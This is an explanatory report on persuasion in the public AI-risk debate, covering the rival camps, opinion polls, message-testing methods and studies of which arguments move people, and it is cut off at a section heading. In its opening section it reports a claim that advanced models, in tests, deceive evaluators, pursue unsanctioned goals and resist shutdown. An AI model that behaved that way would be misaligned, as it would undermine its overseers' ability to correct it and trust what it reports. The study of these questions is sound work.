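# Persuasion and coalition-building in the public debate over AI risk

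## The camps in the AI risk debate and the audiences they try to win

The public debate over AI risk concerns how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence is and what, if anything, governments should do about it. Computer scientists, company executives, investors, campaign groups and elected officials all take part. Some fear existential risk, meaning that humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future. Others think this fear is mistaken or distracts from harm that AI already does, or worry more that regulation will stifle a useful technology. Until about 2023 they argued mostly among themselves. Since then they have competed for the support of a much wider public, including in the November 2026 national election in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

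### Three camps

Safety advocates seek rules or limits on advanced AI mainly because they fear catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute, a polling group sympathetic to regulation, sets out their case in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It argues that in controlled tests the most capable models already pursue goals their operators did not set, deceive evaluators and resist shutdown, and that the abilities that speed up drug discovery also make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. Failures that people can manage today, it argues, would be intolerable in systems that run critical infrastructure or take part in their own further development. Many safety advocates want mandatory testing before a company releases a powerful model, while a more radical wing, including the protest group PauseAI, wants developers to stop building stronger systems until someone can show how to control them.

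AI ethics critics are researchers and campaigners who focus on present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuses. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are among the best known. These critics also want to restrain AI companies, but many distrust talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from people automated systems are hurting now and makes the products sound more powerful than they are.

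Light-touch advocates are companies, investors and officials who want few rules on AI. They argue that AI already widens access to legal and medical expertise and lets small firms work at a scale once open only to large ones, and that premature rules would forfeit those gains and give China a strategic advantage. The AI Policy Institute also summarises this argument. In the United States, light-touch advocates usually ask for one national standard in place of state laws. This is called preemption, where a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject.

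Alliances between the camps change with the issue. Safety advocates and AI ethics critics mostly oppose preemption, but AI ethics critics and light-touch advocates often use similar words to dismiss predictions of extinction. AI companies are also divided. Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models, has given money to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, while Meta has funded super PACs that support candidates friendly to the industry. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A company may want regulation because its leaders fear what they are building, because rules would burden its competitors, or both, and an outsider can rarely tell which.

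Party affiliation doesn't determine people's views on AI regulation either. President Trump has resisted any slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it, but 77% of the Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation.

### Audiences and aims

The largest audience is the general public, most of whom give AI policy little thought. Legislators and their staff are a much smaller audience but have far more power over the result, since they write the bills and choose which experts get a hearing. Campaigners often reach legislators through the public. In December 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress released a poll of 2,257 likely voters, which Common Dreams reported in *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI*. In the poll, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be less inclined to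 support a Democrat in Congress who backed a ban on state AI rules. Four days before the release, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had declined to take a position on the question. The group aimed the results at Jeffries and his Senate counterpart, Chuck Schumer.

Scientists are an audience because the other audiences rely on them, so a camp that loses researchers will find it harder to win anyone else. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 48% of respondents chose independent experts outside government and industry as one of the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, against 33% for a new federal agency and 21% for AI companies. Company employees matter because their employers need them. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract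 for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Rival camps are also an audience. An advocate may hope to convert them, but more often wants them to join a shared campaign or stop opposing a particular bill.

An argument that persuades one audience may be less persuasive to another. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment in which 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. The proposals differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or firms held authority, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety rather than innovation first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other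 feature. Respondents who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job favoured safety less strongly than everyone else did, and government authority more strongly. This result is exploratory and these respondents are not legislators, but it suggests that a message that persuades the public could be less persuasive in a ministry or a congressional office.

Advocates can want three things from an audience. *Persuasion* changes what someone believes or supports, as when an advocate of light-touch regulation convinces a voter who wanted strict state laws that they would help China. *Mobilisation* gets people who already agree to act, as when organisers bring residents who dislike a planned data centre to the zoning hearing. *Salience* is how important people think an issue is relative to others, and a campaign can raise it without changing anyone's opinion. Opinion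 on AI and its salience can change by very different amounts. In Navigator Research's polling, the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI rose from 60% to 66% between December 2025 and October 2026. Over the same months, the share who placed AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress tripled.

The distinction affects how a campaign should spend its money. If two-thirds of people already want more rules, another argument for rules can win over at most the remaining third. A legislator can safely ignore a large majority who will never base their vote on the issue, but may have to give way to a much smaller group who will.

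### From private persuasion to mass politics

From the early 2000s, a few academics and online writers argued that machines more intelligent than humans might escape human control. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. People who accepted the argument took it to researchers, donors, technology founders and later government officials, and gathered endorsements from eminent scientists such as Stephen Hawking. Few of them tried to reach voters, and many feared that a public campaign would garble the argument or tie it to one political party. This quiet approach placed sympathetic people in influential jobs, some in the American and British governments. But the warnings also advertised superhuman AI as achievable and immensely powerful, and some people who heard them, including founders of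 OpenAI, set out to build it. Critics still hold this against the approach.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave the public a specific AI product to form opinions about. In 2023, one open letter asked for a six-month pause and another ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and newspapers and heads of government began to discuss existential risk. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found broad support for regulation. It studied measures ranging from slowing development to outright bans. People who trusted the government were more inclined to favour such measures, and people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to.

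Support of this kind had few consequences while hardly anyone voted on it. Two disputes closer to home brought AI into ordinary politics. The first was over federal preemption of state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill; the Senate removed the ban, and a new bill for a temporary one followed in September. The second was over data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI systems run. In December 2025, 32% of Americans opposed having one in their community. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026), written for Navigator Research, reported that by September 2026 opposition had risen to 58%, and the share strongly opposed had doubled to 36%. Opponents' main worries were energy bills and water.

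By then the debate had the usual features of American politics, including super PACs, a cross-party declaration in March 2026, and candidates with positions to defend. Some positions had become hard to predict. Heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), while the president argued against one. After the November midterms, Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reported that 3,000 surveyed voters favoured more regulation against AI's risks by a margin of 48 points. Navigator, a progressive project, presented this as a win for the progressive side of the argument, though its own October poll had found that 61% of Republicans also wanted more regulation.

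### American opinion in late 2026

Pollsters of different political leanings have found broad support for AI rules. In Navigator's October survey, only 12% of Americans wanted less regulation, and even among those who said they love the technology, 57% wanted more. In May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 77% of registered voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, and 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, found that 64% think AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

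In December 2025, only 7% of Americans named AI among their five priorities for the president and Congress. Navigator Research recorded 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest growth of any issue it tested that year. That put AI level with crime and taxes but well behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). Most of the rise came in about two months, when company leaders were asking for a slowdown and data centres had become an issue in major races. The polls cannot show how much each of these contributed, or how many of the 21% were thinking of human survival rather than their electricity bills.

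How important AI appears to the public depends heavily on what a poll asks. *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll for the news outlet Puck, asked people to name the single biggest issue facing the country, and almost nobody named AI. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) let registered voters call as many issues "very important" as they liked, and a far larger share chose AI, although it still ranked only eleventh of sixteen issues.

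| Question | Pollster and date | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| Single biggest issue facing the country | Puck, June 2026 | 1% |
| Biggest or second biggest issue | Puck, June 2026 | 4% |
| Among the top five priorities for the president and Congress | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 21% |
| Very important to the respondent's midterm vote | Pew Research Center, October 2026 | 44% |

Some of the difference between the first two rows and the last two must reflect the months between them, but Navigator's figure was still only 11% in August, so most of it is probably due to the different questions. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac University poll in which nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails. The same caution applies here, because the question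 invites people to imagine choosing a candidate on AI alone, which hardly anyone does.

Wording changes the apparent level of support for rules too, though less dramatically. Pollsters and campaigners alike rely on framing, which means choosing the aspect of an issue to put in front of an audience. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways. Support was lowest, at 59%, when the question proposed national-security tests for the most capable models, and highest, at 78%, when it set mandatory standards against no regulation at all. Oversight won every time, which is good evidence that the majority is real, but the size of the majority was partly the pollster's choice. The clearest case concerned a ban on local data centres. Against data centres with no AI-specific rules, the ban drew 57%. Against data centres with guardrails, the identical ban drew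 38% and lost. (The institute recruited its respondents from online panels that people join voluntarily, so the gaps between its questions deserve more trust than the exact percentages.)

Neither party has a consistent lead in polls on which would handle AI better. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported in April 2026 that voters favored the Democrats 51% to 46%, a difference within the margin of error. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults in July which party they agreed with on AI policy, 51% said neither.

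Opinion about who should write the rules is just as unsettled. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. But when a December 2025 poll offered a longer list of possible overseers, the technology industry came first with 28%, just ahead of state governments and Congress (Fox News, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). People who want AI to slow down do not necessarily dread it. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in March that 57% of respondents thought AI was advancing too fast, yet the same sample leaned towards optimism about its future by 44% to 41%.

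## How researchers measure whether a message changes minds

Polls record what people think at a given moment. A campaign choosing between two advertisements needs to know how many people each would win over. This is harder to measure because nobody can observe the same person both with and without having seen an advertisement. Campaigners and academics use four main methods, of which only the randomised experiment isolates a message's effect on opinion. Such an experiment often needs thousands of participants.

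### Four ways to test a message

In a *randomised experiment*, a computer randomly chooses which participants see the message. The others form a control group, who see nothing or watch a placebo, such as a video about the dangers of texting while driving. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment should give the groups about the same mix of ages, parties and prior beliefs, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the message. That average difference is the *treatment effect*. The drawback is that participants sit through the message because they have agreed to, often for pay, so the experiment measures its effect on an attentive audience. Outside a survey, many of them would skip the message.

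In a *before-and-after survey*, people answer a question, hear or read the message, and answer the question again. This is cheap, and it works at a public event where the organisers can't send half the audience away. But the change between the two answers also includes the effects of anything else that happened in between. Some people raise their answer because they think the organisers would like them to. Others think harder the second time, or can't remember their first answer. A control group that answered twice without the message would show how much of the change has causes like these.

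*MaxDiff* (maximum difference scaling) is a forced-choice method for ranking messages. Each participant sees a few messages from a list, picks the most and least convincing, and repeats the exercise with other sets from the same list. A statistical model turns these choices into a score for each message. People tend to be generous when they rate messages one at a time, so forcing them to choose separates messages that would otherwise get similar ratings. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, has published a ranking of this kind. MaxDiff scores are only relative, so a message can rank first even if nothing on the list persuades anyone.

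In a *dial test*, a focus group watches a speech or an advertisement, and each person turns a handheld dial up or down as their reaction changes. Software plots the group's average reading for each second of the video, and a moderator then asks the group about the peaks and dips. Campaigners use this to find and cut sentences that annoy people, and the research firm Engagious has run dial tests on AI messages. But a high reading may come from people who agreed before the video started, and a group of a few dozen is too small to represent the public.

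MaxDiff and dial tests both record how convincing people find a message, which can differ from how much it changes their minds. Researchers have often defended such ratings on the grounds that people who rate a message highly also tend to move further towards its position. O'Keefe's *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that this correlation cannot show which of two messages is better. Even if each message has the most effect on the people who rate it highest, one message can earn higher average ratings while the other moves more people.

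In research from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, people's ratings of messages suggested differences in persuasiveness that experiments could not confirm. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports two pre-tests in which participants rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message. In later experiments on four messages, all four made people more willing to follow public health guidance than no message did, but none was consistently more effective than a standard public health message.

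Most experiments record what people say they think rather than what they do. This limitation seems to matter little for choosing between messages. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) examined 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The advantage of one version over another was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

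### Effect sizes and sample sizes

The treatment effect is a subtraction:

> effect = average answer in the message group − average answer in the control group

Any two random groups differ a little by luck. The standard error estimates how large that difference usually is:

> standard error = √( s₁² / n₁ + s₀² / n₀ )

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the message and control groups, and s₁² and s₀² are the variances of their answers, which measure how spread out the answers are. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. It is largest, at 0.25, when opinion splits evenly. The margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, and in about 95% of experiments the estimated effect falls within that distance of the true effect.

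Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement for AI regulation, another 1,000 do not, and support is near 50% in both groups. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points, and the margin of error is about 4.4 points. If the advertisement raises support by 2 points, this experiment will usually fail to distinguish it from a useless one. It would detect the effect about one time in seven, and only when its estimate exceeded 4.4 points, more than double the true effect. A campaign that runs many small experiments and publicises the successful ones will therefore overstate its messages' effects.

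Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, which they call 80% power. For a yes-or-no question, this requires roughly:

> people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / effect²

The 0.84 is the number of extra standard errors needed to raise the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. If opinion is evenly split, detecting a 2-point effect takes about 9,800 people per group, or nearly 20,000 in all. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so detecting a 1-point difference between two messages' effects takes about 39,000 people per message. Researchers need fewer people if they ask participants about their party and existing views beforehand and adjust for the answers. If those answers account for half of the variation in the outcome, the required sample also halves.

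### Two small studies of AI risk arguments

Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a group known for its surveys of AI researchers, had written up a set of arguments that AI endangers humanity, and they wanted to know whether the ones they found weak would also fail to persuade the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports their survey of about 570 Americans over four rounds, with about 500 people in the main round. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again.

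Ten of the arguments matched those in Grace and Young's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024). One of them is that people who broadly agree today might, if they had much more power, choose futures that others would consider catastrophic. The eleventh was a control, which Grace and Young introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, although it was only an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

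In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points among people who read a real argument. Estimates were fairly high overall, averaging 24% with a median of 11%. If the arguments had no effect, and people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, a gap as large as 20% to 15% would still occur around 6% of the time.

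Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, although only two arguments did worse at raising estimates. The rating question may partly explain this, because the music text is a decent argument that AI will change music, and a participant could call it compelling without thinking it showed any danger. The ratings were also hard to interpret for real arguments. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

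The answer format also changed the results. Some participants typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers far more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Button users gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Young thought the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look more acceptable. Because the answer format can matter this much, an average shift of 1.3 points is hard to take seriously.

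In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Estimates rose overall in the second and fourth rounds, after the counterarguments were removed, and Grace and Young concluded that the counterarguments had caused the first-round fall. That is plausible, but they were comparing different rounds, and the first was very small. A proper test would show the counterarguments to a random half of one sample.

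Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to build catastrophic tools, raised estimates the most. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent came second. The appeal to expert opinion came last, perhaps because it put the experts' estimate at about 5%, lower than many participants' initial estimates. With around 45 people per argument, the share who raised their estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points, so much of this ranking could be due to chance. Grace and Young called the survey a "small and scrappy poll" and said they had done no careful analysis or error checking.

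A more formal study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may be better able to interpret human values. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

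Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 kept the same one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the median could move only from the middle of one range to the middle of the next, so the mean better reflects the change. Agreement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

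Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but acknowledge that two people are weak evidence.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they started with higher estimates of the risk than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The study also had no control group. Participants knew that the organisers would compare their answers, and Kestin and Soares accept that some may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, which anonymity reduces but does not remove. They calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if changes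 tended upward than if increases and decreases were equally likely. This is strong evidence that the answers rose, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from politeness towards the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors. When an event has more applicants than seats, organisers could assign seats by lottery and survey the people who missed out as a control group.

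### Evidence from political campaigns

Much larger experiments have been run in ordinary politics. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns commissioned in 2018 and 2020 from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements on more than 500,000 participants. Each participant watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement. Most then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 100-point scale. The researchers had access to every such experiment that Swayable ran, so campaigns could not skew the findings by releasing only flattering results.

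| Elections | Average participants per advertisement | Average effect on vote choice | Spread of true effects (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 479 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 348 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The spread for 2018 comes from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects a value of 1.5 in the original text. Effects were smallest in the presidential race, probably because most voters already had firm opinions of Donald Trump. Views on AI are less settled, so messages about AI might have larger effects than the presidential ads did. But the archive contains only ads about candidates, so the numbers may not carry over exactly.

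The advertisements' effects differed little in absolute terms, but it was common for an advertisement to be 50% more or less effective than average. To find out why, Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code each advertisement for tone, messenger, emotional appeal, use of facts, production quality and other features that academics and consultants consider important. In 39 comparisons across elections, only one feature consistently predicted success. "Pushier" advertisements, which told viewers more aggressively what to think or do, improved candidates' favourability in both sets of 2020 races, but they did not consistently improve vote choice.

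If general rules do not identify the best advertisement, a campaign has to test its own. Hewitt and colleagues simulated the benefits of testing and found that campaigns should spend at least a tenth of their advertising budget on experiments. A campaign with $5 million would gain about 15,000 extra votes by testing, compared with 1,600 for a campaign with $1 million. Testing therefore favours the better-funded side. The method assumes that a message that wins in one month will still win in another. Retests of several policy advertisements after six months suggest that the better ones usually do.

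Professional judgement is a poor substitute for testing. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of 172 written messages about 21 issues, including marijuana, student debt and border security. The researchers took the messages from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). They randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three issues or no messages, which produced 67,215 observations. They then asked 1,524 people who worked in politics and 21,247 laypeople to predict how well the messages had worked.

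Political practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance at predicting messages' effects. Laypeople overestimated the effects, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Experience and knowledge of the issue made no real difference. According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, 83% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than six years and 91% had helped to develop political messages. Since 72% were Democrats and 11% Republicans, the study provides less evidence about Republican strategists.

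Professionals have done better in other forecasting studies. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive* (2024) found that practitioners were better at identifying the most effective interventions, while academics were better at identifying the least effective. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages encouraging Americans to wear masks. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects. The confidence of campaigners on either side of the AI debate is therefore weak evidence that their messages work.

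### How fast effects fade

Swayable measured opinion as soon as the video ended. The same advertisement has far less effect when broadcast, because viewers ignore it or forget it before they vote. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that an advertisement's effect in the field is about one-hundredth of its effect in a survey. In 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Campaigns did persuade voters they contacted long before election day when they measured the result immediately, but the effect faded before the vote.

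Some effects disappear within days. In 2006, political scientists worked with the re-election campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry to randomise when his television advertisements ran in different parts of the state. His support rose while they were on air but had largely fallen back a week later. Longer arguments can have more lasting effects. In experiments by Alexander Coppock and two co-authors, people who read a newspaper opinion piece still differed in their views from the control group a month later.

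Researchers know little about which kinds of message have the longest-lasting effects. Hewitt and colleagues note that an advertisement that does best in an immediate test might later be less persuasive than one that starts weakly but fades more slowly. The immediate result may be enough for a campaign trying to influence a vote in Congress next week. Safety advocates who want the public to take existential risk seriously for years need evidence about persistence. Neither study of AI arguments provides any, because Grace and Young took their second estimate in the same sitting as the first, and Kestin and Soares took theirs before the audience went home.

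## Which dangers to talk about: extinction, everyday harms and real incidents

Safety advocates who think AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to say so first. Some lead with extinction because they fear it most. Others lead with lost jobs or chatbots that harm children because they expect more people to listen. In the studies so far, people usually rank extinction low among reasons to act on AI. But reading about catastrophe does change some people's views, so these rankings are weaker evidence against extinction messages than they seem. Such messages may work better when they point to something that has already happened or a remedy people think would work.

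### The case for leading with extinction

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country made it, and that governments should agree to stop its development. People who believe this have a practical reason to say so, because voters who have heard only about unemployment may ask for retraining schemes, which would do nothing to stop a company from building a system it can't control.

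Soares has also argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so if an advocate sounds embarrassed to mention extinction, they learn that the idea is embarrassing. The Harvard book talk offers some support for bluntness. None of the newcomers there lowered their estimate of the risk, and Kestin and Soares found that the newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. If plain talk of human extinction made newcomers recoil, a few of them should have lowered their estimates. But people who recoil from the subject probably don't go to a talk with that title.

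The campaign group ControlAI raises extinction directly with legislators. *Sign our open statement* opens with warnings from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads that AI threatens human extinction, and calls for governments to set binding rules against dangerous models. More than 200,000 people have signed it, and more than 100 British lawmakers from several parties have backed ControlAI's statement on AI risk. The group won over these lawmakers with about three full-time staff, largely by briefing them in person. A briefing suits an unfamiliar argument better than an advertisement does, because the legislator has set time aside, can raise an objection and hear the answer, and is then asked for something easy to do.

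Nobody compared briefings about extinction with briefings about jobs, so those numbers don't show that extinction briefings work better. Lawmakers who accept such a meeting may also be more open to the argument than those who decline, and signing a statement is much easier than voting against one's party. Britain's promised AI bill was still stalled in mid-2026. The campaign does show that many politicians will sign a warning about extinction, which advocates of a quieter approach had doubted.

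### The case for leading with jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument against opening with extinction. Its four authors, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, take the danger seriously. They want strong rules on AI and think only public pressure will produce them. They argue that three years of prominent warnings have failed to create a mass movement, and they give three psychological reasons.

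Warnings that AI could cause human extinction may fail to persuade people for three reasons. First, people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend the beliefs they already hold, so a message that everyone will die may get their attention and then make them dismiss it. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development sounds unrealistic. Third, people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

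The first reason is the weakest. In Many Labs 4, 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and found little or no effect. The third has some support from climate research. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) tested 17 ways of encouraging climate action on 7,624 people. Those that emphasised social relevance were the most effective at getting people to share news articles. But sharing an article is a small act, and reviews of climate research disagree about whether making a distant threat feel closer leads people to do more.

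Trippenbach and colleagues also cite online search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even when prominent scientists signed open letters about it. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Of those surveyed, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

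An advocate whose main fear is extinction needs reason to think that anger about these harms will lead to rules that also reduce the larger danger. British internet law is a hopeful precedent. After 14-year-old Molly Russell took her own life, her father campaigned against the material that Instagram had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act that followed reaches far beyond material about self-harm, and ministers can extend it without a new act. A law that makes companies test chatbots for danger to children could likewise expand to cover help with biological weapons, and independent testing and incident reporting are useful against both dangers.

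A system can pass every safety test and still replace an accountant, so voters angry about unemployment have little reason to ask for safety tests. No one has yet shown that a law about children and chatbots would lead to limits on the most capable models. An advocate who campaigns on a lesser worry in the hope of getting those limits may also look deceptive.

### What the Seismic ranking measured

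Trippenbach and colleagues tested their argument on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and ranked them with MaxDiff, a forced-choice method. Each person answered 15 questions that each showed four messages, so they saw every message about three times.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children came next and were the most consistent, since all three did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores, while people more often chose those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall. It was last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the study's abstract describes it as the lowest theme "across all demographics".

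The result probably shows what Americans found compelling that month. Like any MaxDiff ranking, it is much weaker evidence about what would change their minds. Someone who has worried for years about losing their job may pick the jobs message every time, even though it tells them nothing new, and a person who ranks the extinction message last may still be a little more worried after reading it.

The researchers wanted messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they did not measure whether anyone did. The winning theme, jobs, might persuade people without leading them to call Congress. Focus group participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political problem, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

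With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can also lower the whole theme's score. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality did very badly. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, which means people chose the other two messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Different extinction messages might also have done better. The authors chose the wording and had already argued that extinction was a poor theme. Independent researchers could settle this by repeating the test with messages each side considers its best.

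The middling score for messages about weapons of mass destruction matters because an attack with an AI-designed weapon could kill millions. Americans may therefore be less resistant to talk of catastrophe in general than to talk of a catastrophe they can't picture. Trump voters and the oldest respondents liked the weapons messages most.

### A test of willingness to act

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, planned to assign people at random to read about one of several AI harms, then see whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign group. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the project's funding page on Manifund, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who campaign on it.

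The March 2026 trial included 3,467 British adults. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The British study, which has a stronger design, agrees with the American Seismic study that extinction does badly. The two disagree about jobs, which came first among Americans in October but well behind environmental harms among Britons in March. Part of this difference may be because the Seismic study had no environmental theme. The British index seems to set the most effective topic at 100. If so, extinction's score of 14 shows that it moved people much less than environmental harm did, but not how it compares with reading nothing.

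Differences between topics ranked next to each other also call for caution. If the trial kept the eight groups in the original plan, each had about 430 people. When about a quarter of people sign a petition, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about six percentage points. The gap between the top and bottom of the index is more convincing than the exact order of the topics in between.

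Supporters of the everyday approach sometimes compare turnout instead, but they are comparing a march with a petition. About 300 people came to what PauseAI called its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was dropped. Signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a march. ControlAI's statement on extinction has over 200,000 signatures, although it draws on a far larger population than one town. The London march also wasn't a clean test of the extinction message. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that a coalition organised the march, and that its demands included binding citizens' assemblies as well as a global pause on frontier research.

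### Conflicting figures on fear of losing control

The figures in circulation don't establish that years of warnings have made people less worried about AI. Such an effect would be a strong argument for changing the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%, citing polls that include a 2023 British government survey and the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey. Some advocates have since claimed that Seismic's research shows such concern falling from 67% to 36% in two years.

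The claim of a two-year fall and the claim of a steady 60% both rest on Seismic's polling, but they can't both describe answers to the same question. Seismic did its five-country fieldwork in June 2025, so the two-year trend probably starts from someone else's poll, with different wording and perhaps different countries. The claim of a steady 60% has the same weakness because it also combines separate polls. The supposed fall is not sound evidence that talk of extinction backfires. Measuring a trend requires asking the same population the same question repeatedly, and even a real fall could have other causes, such as people growing used to chatbots.

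### Real incidents as evidence

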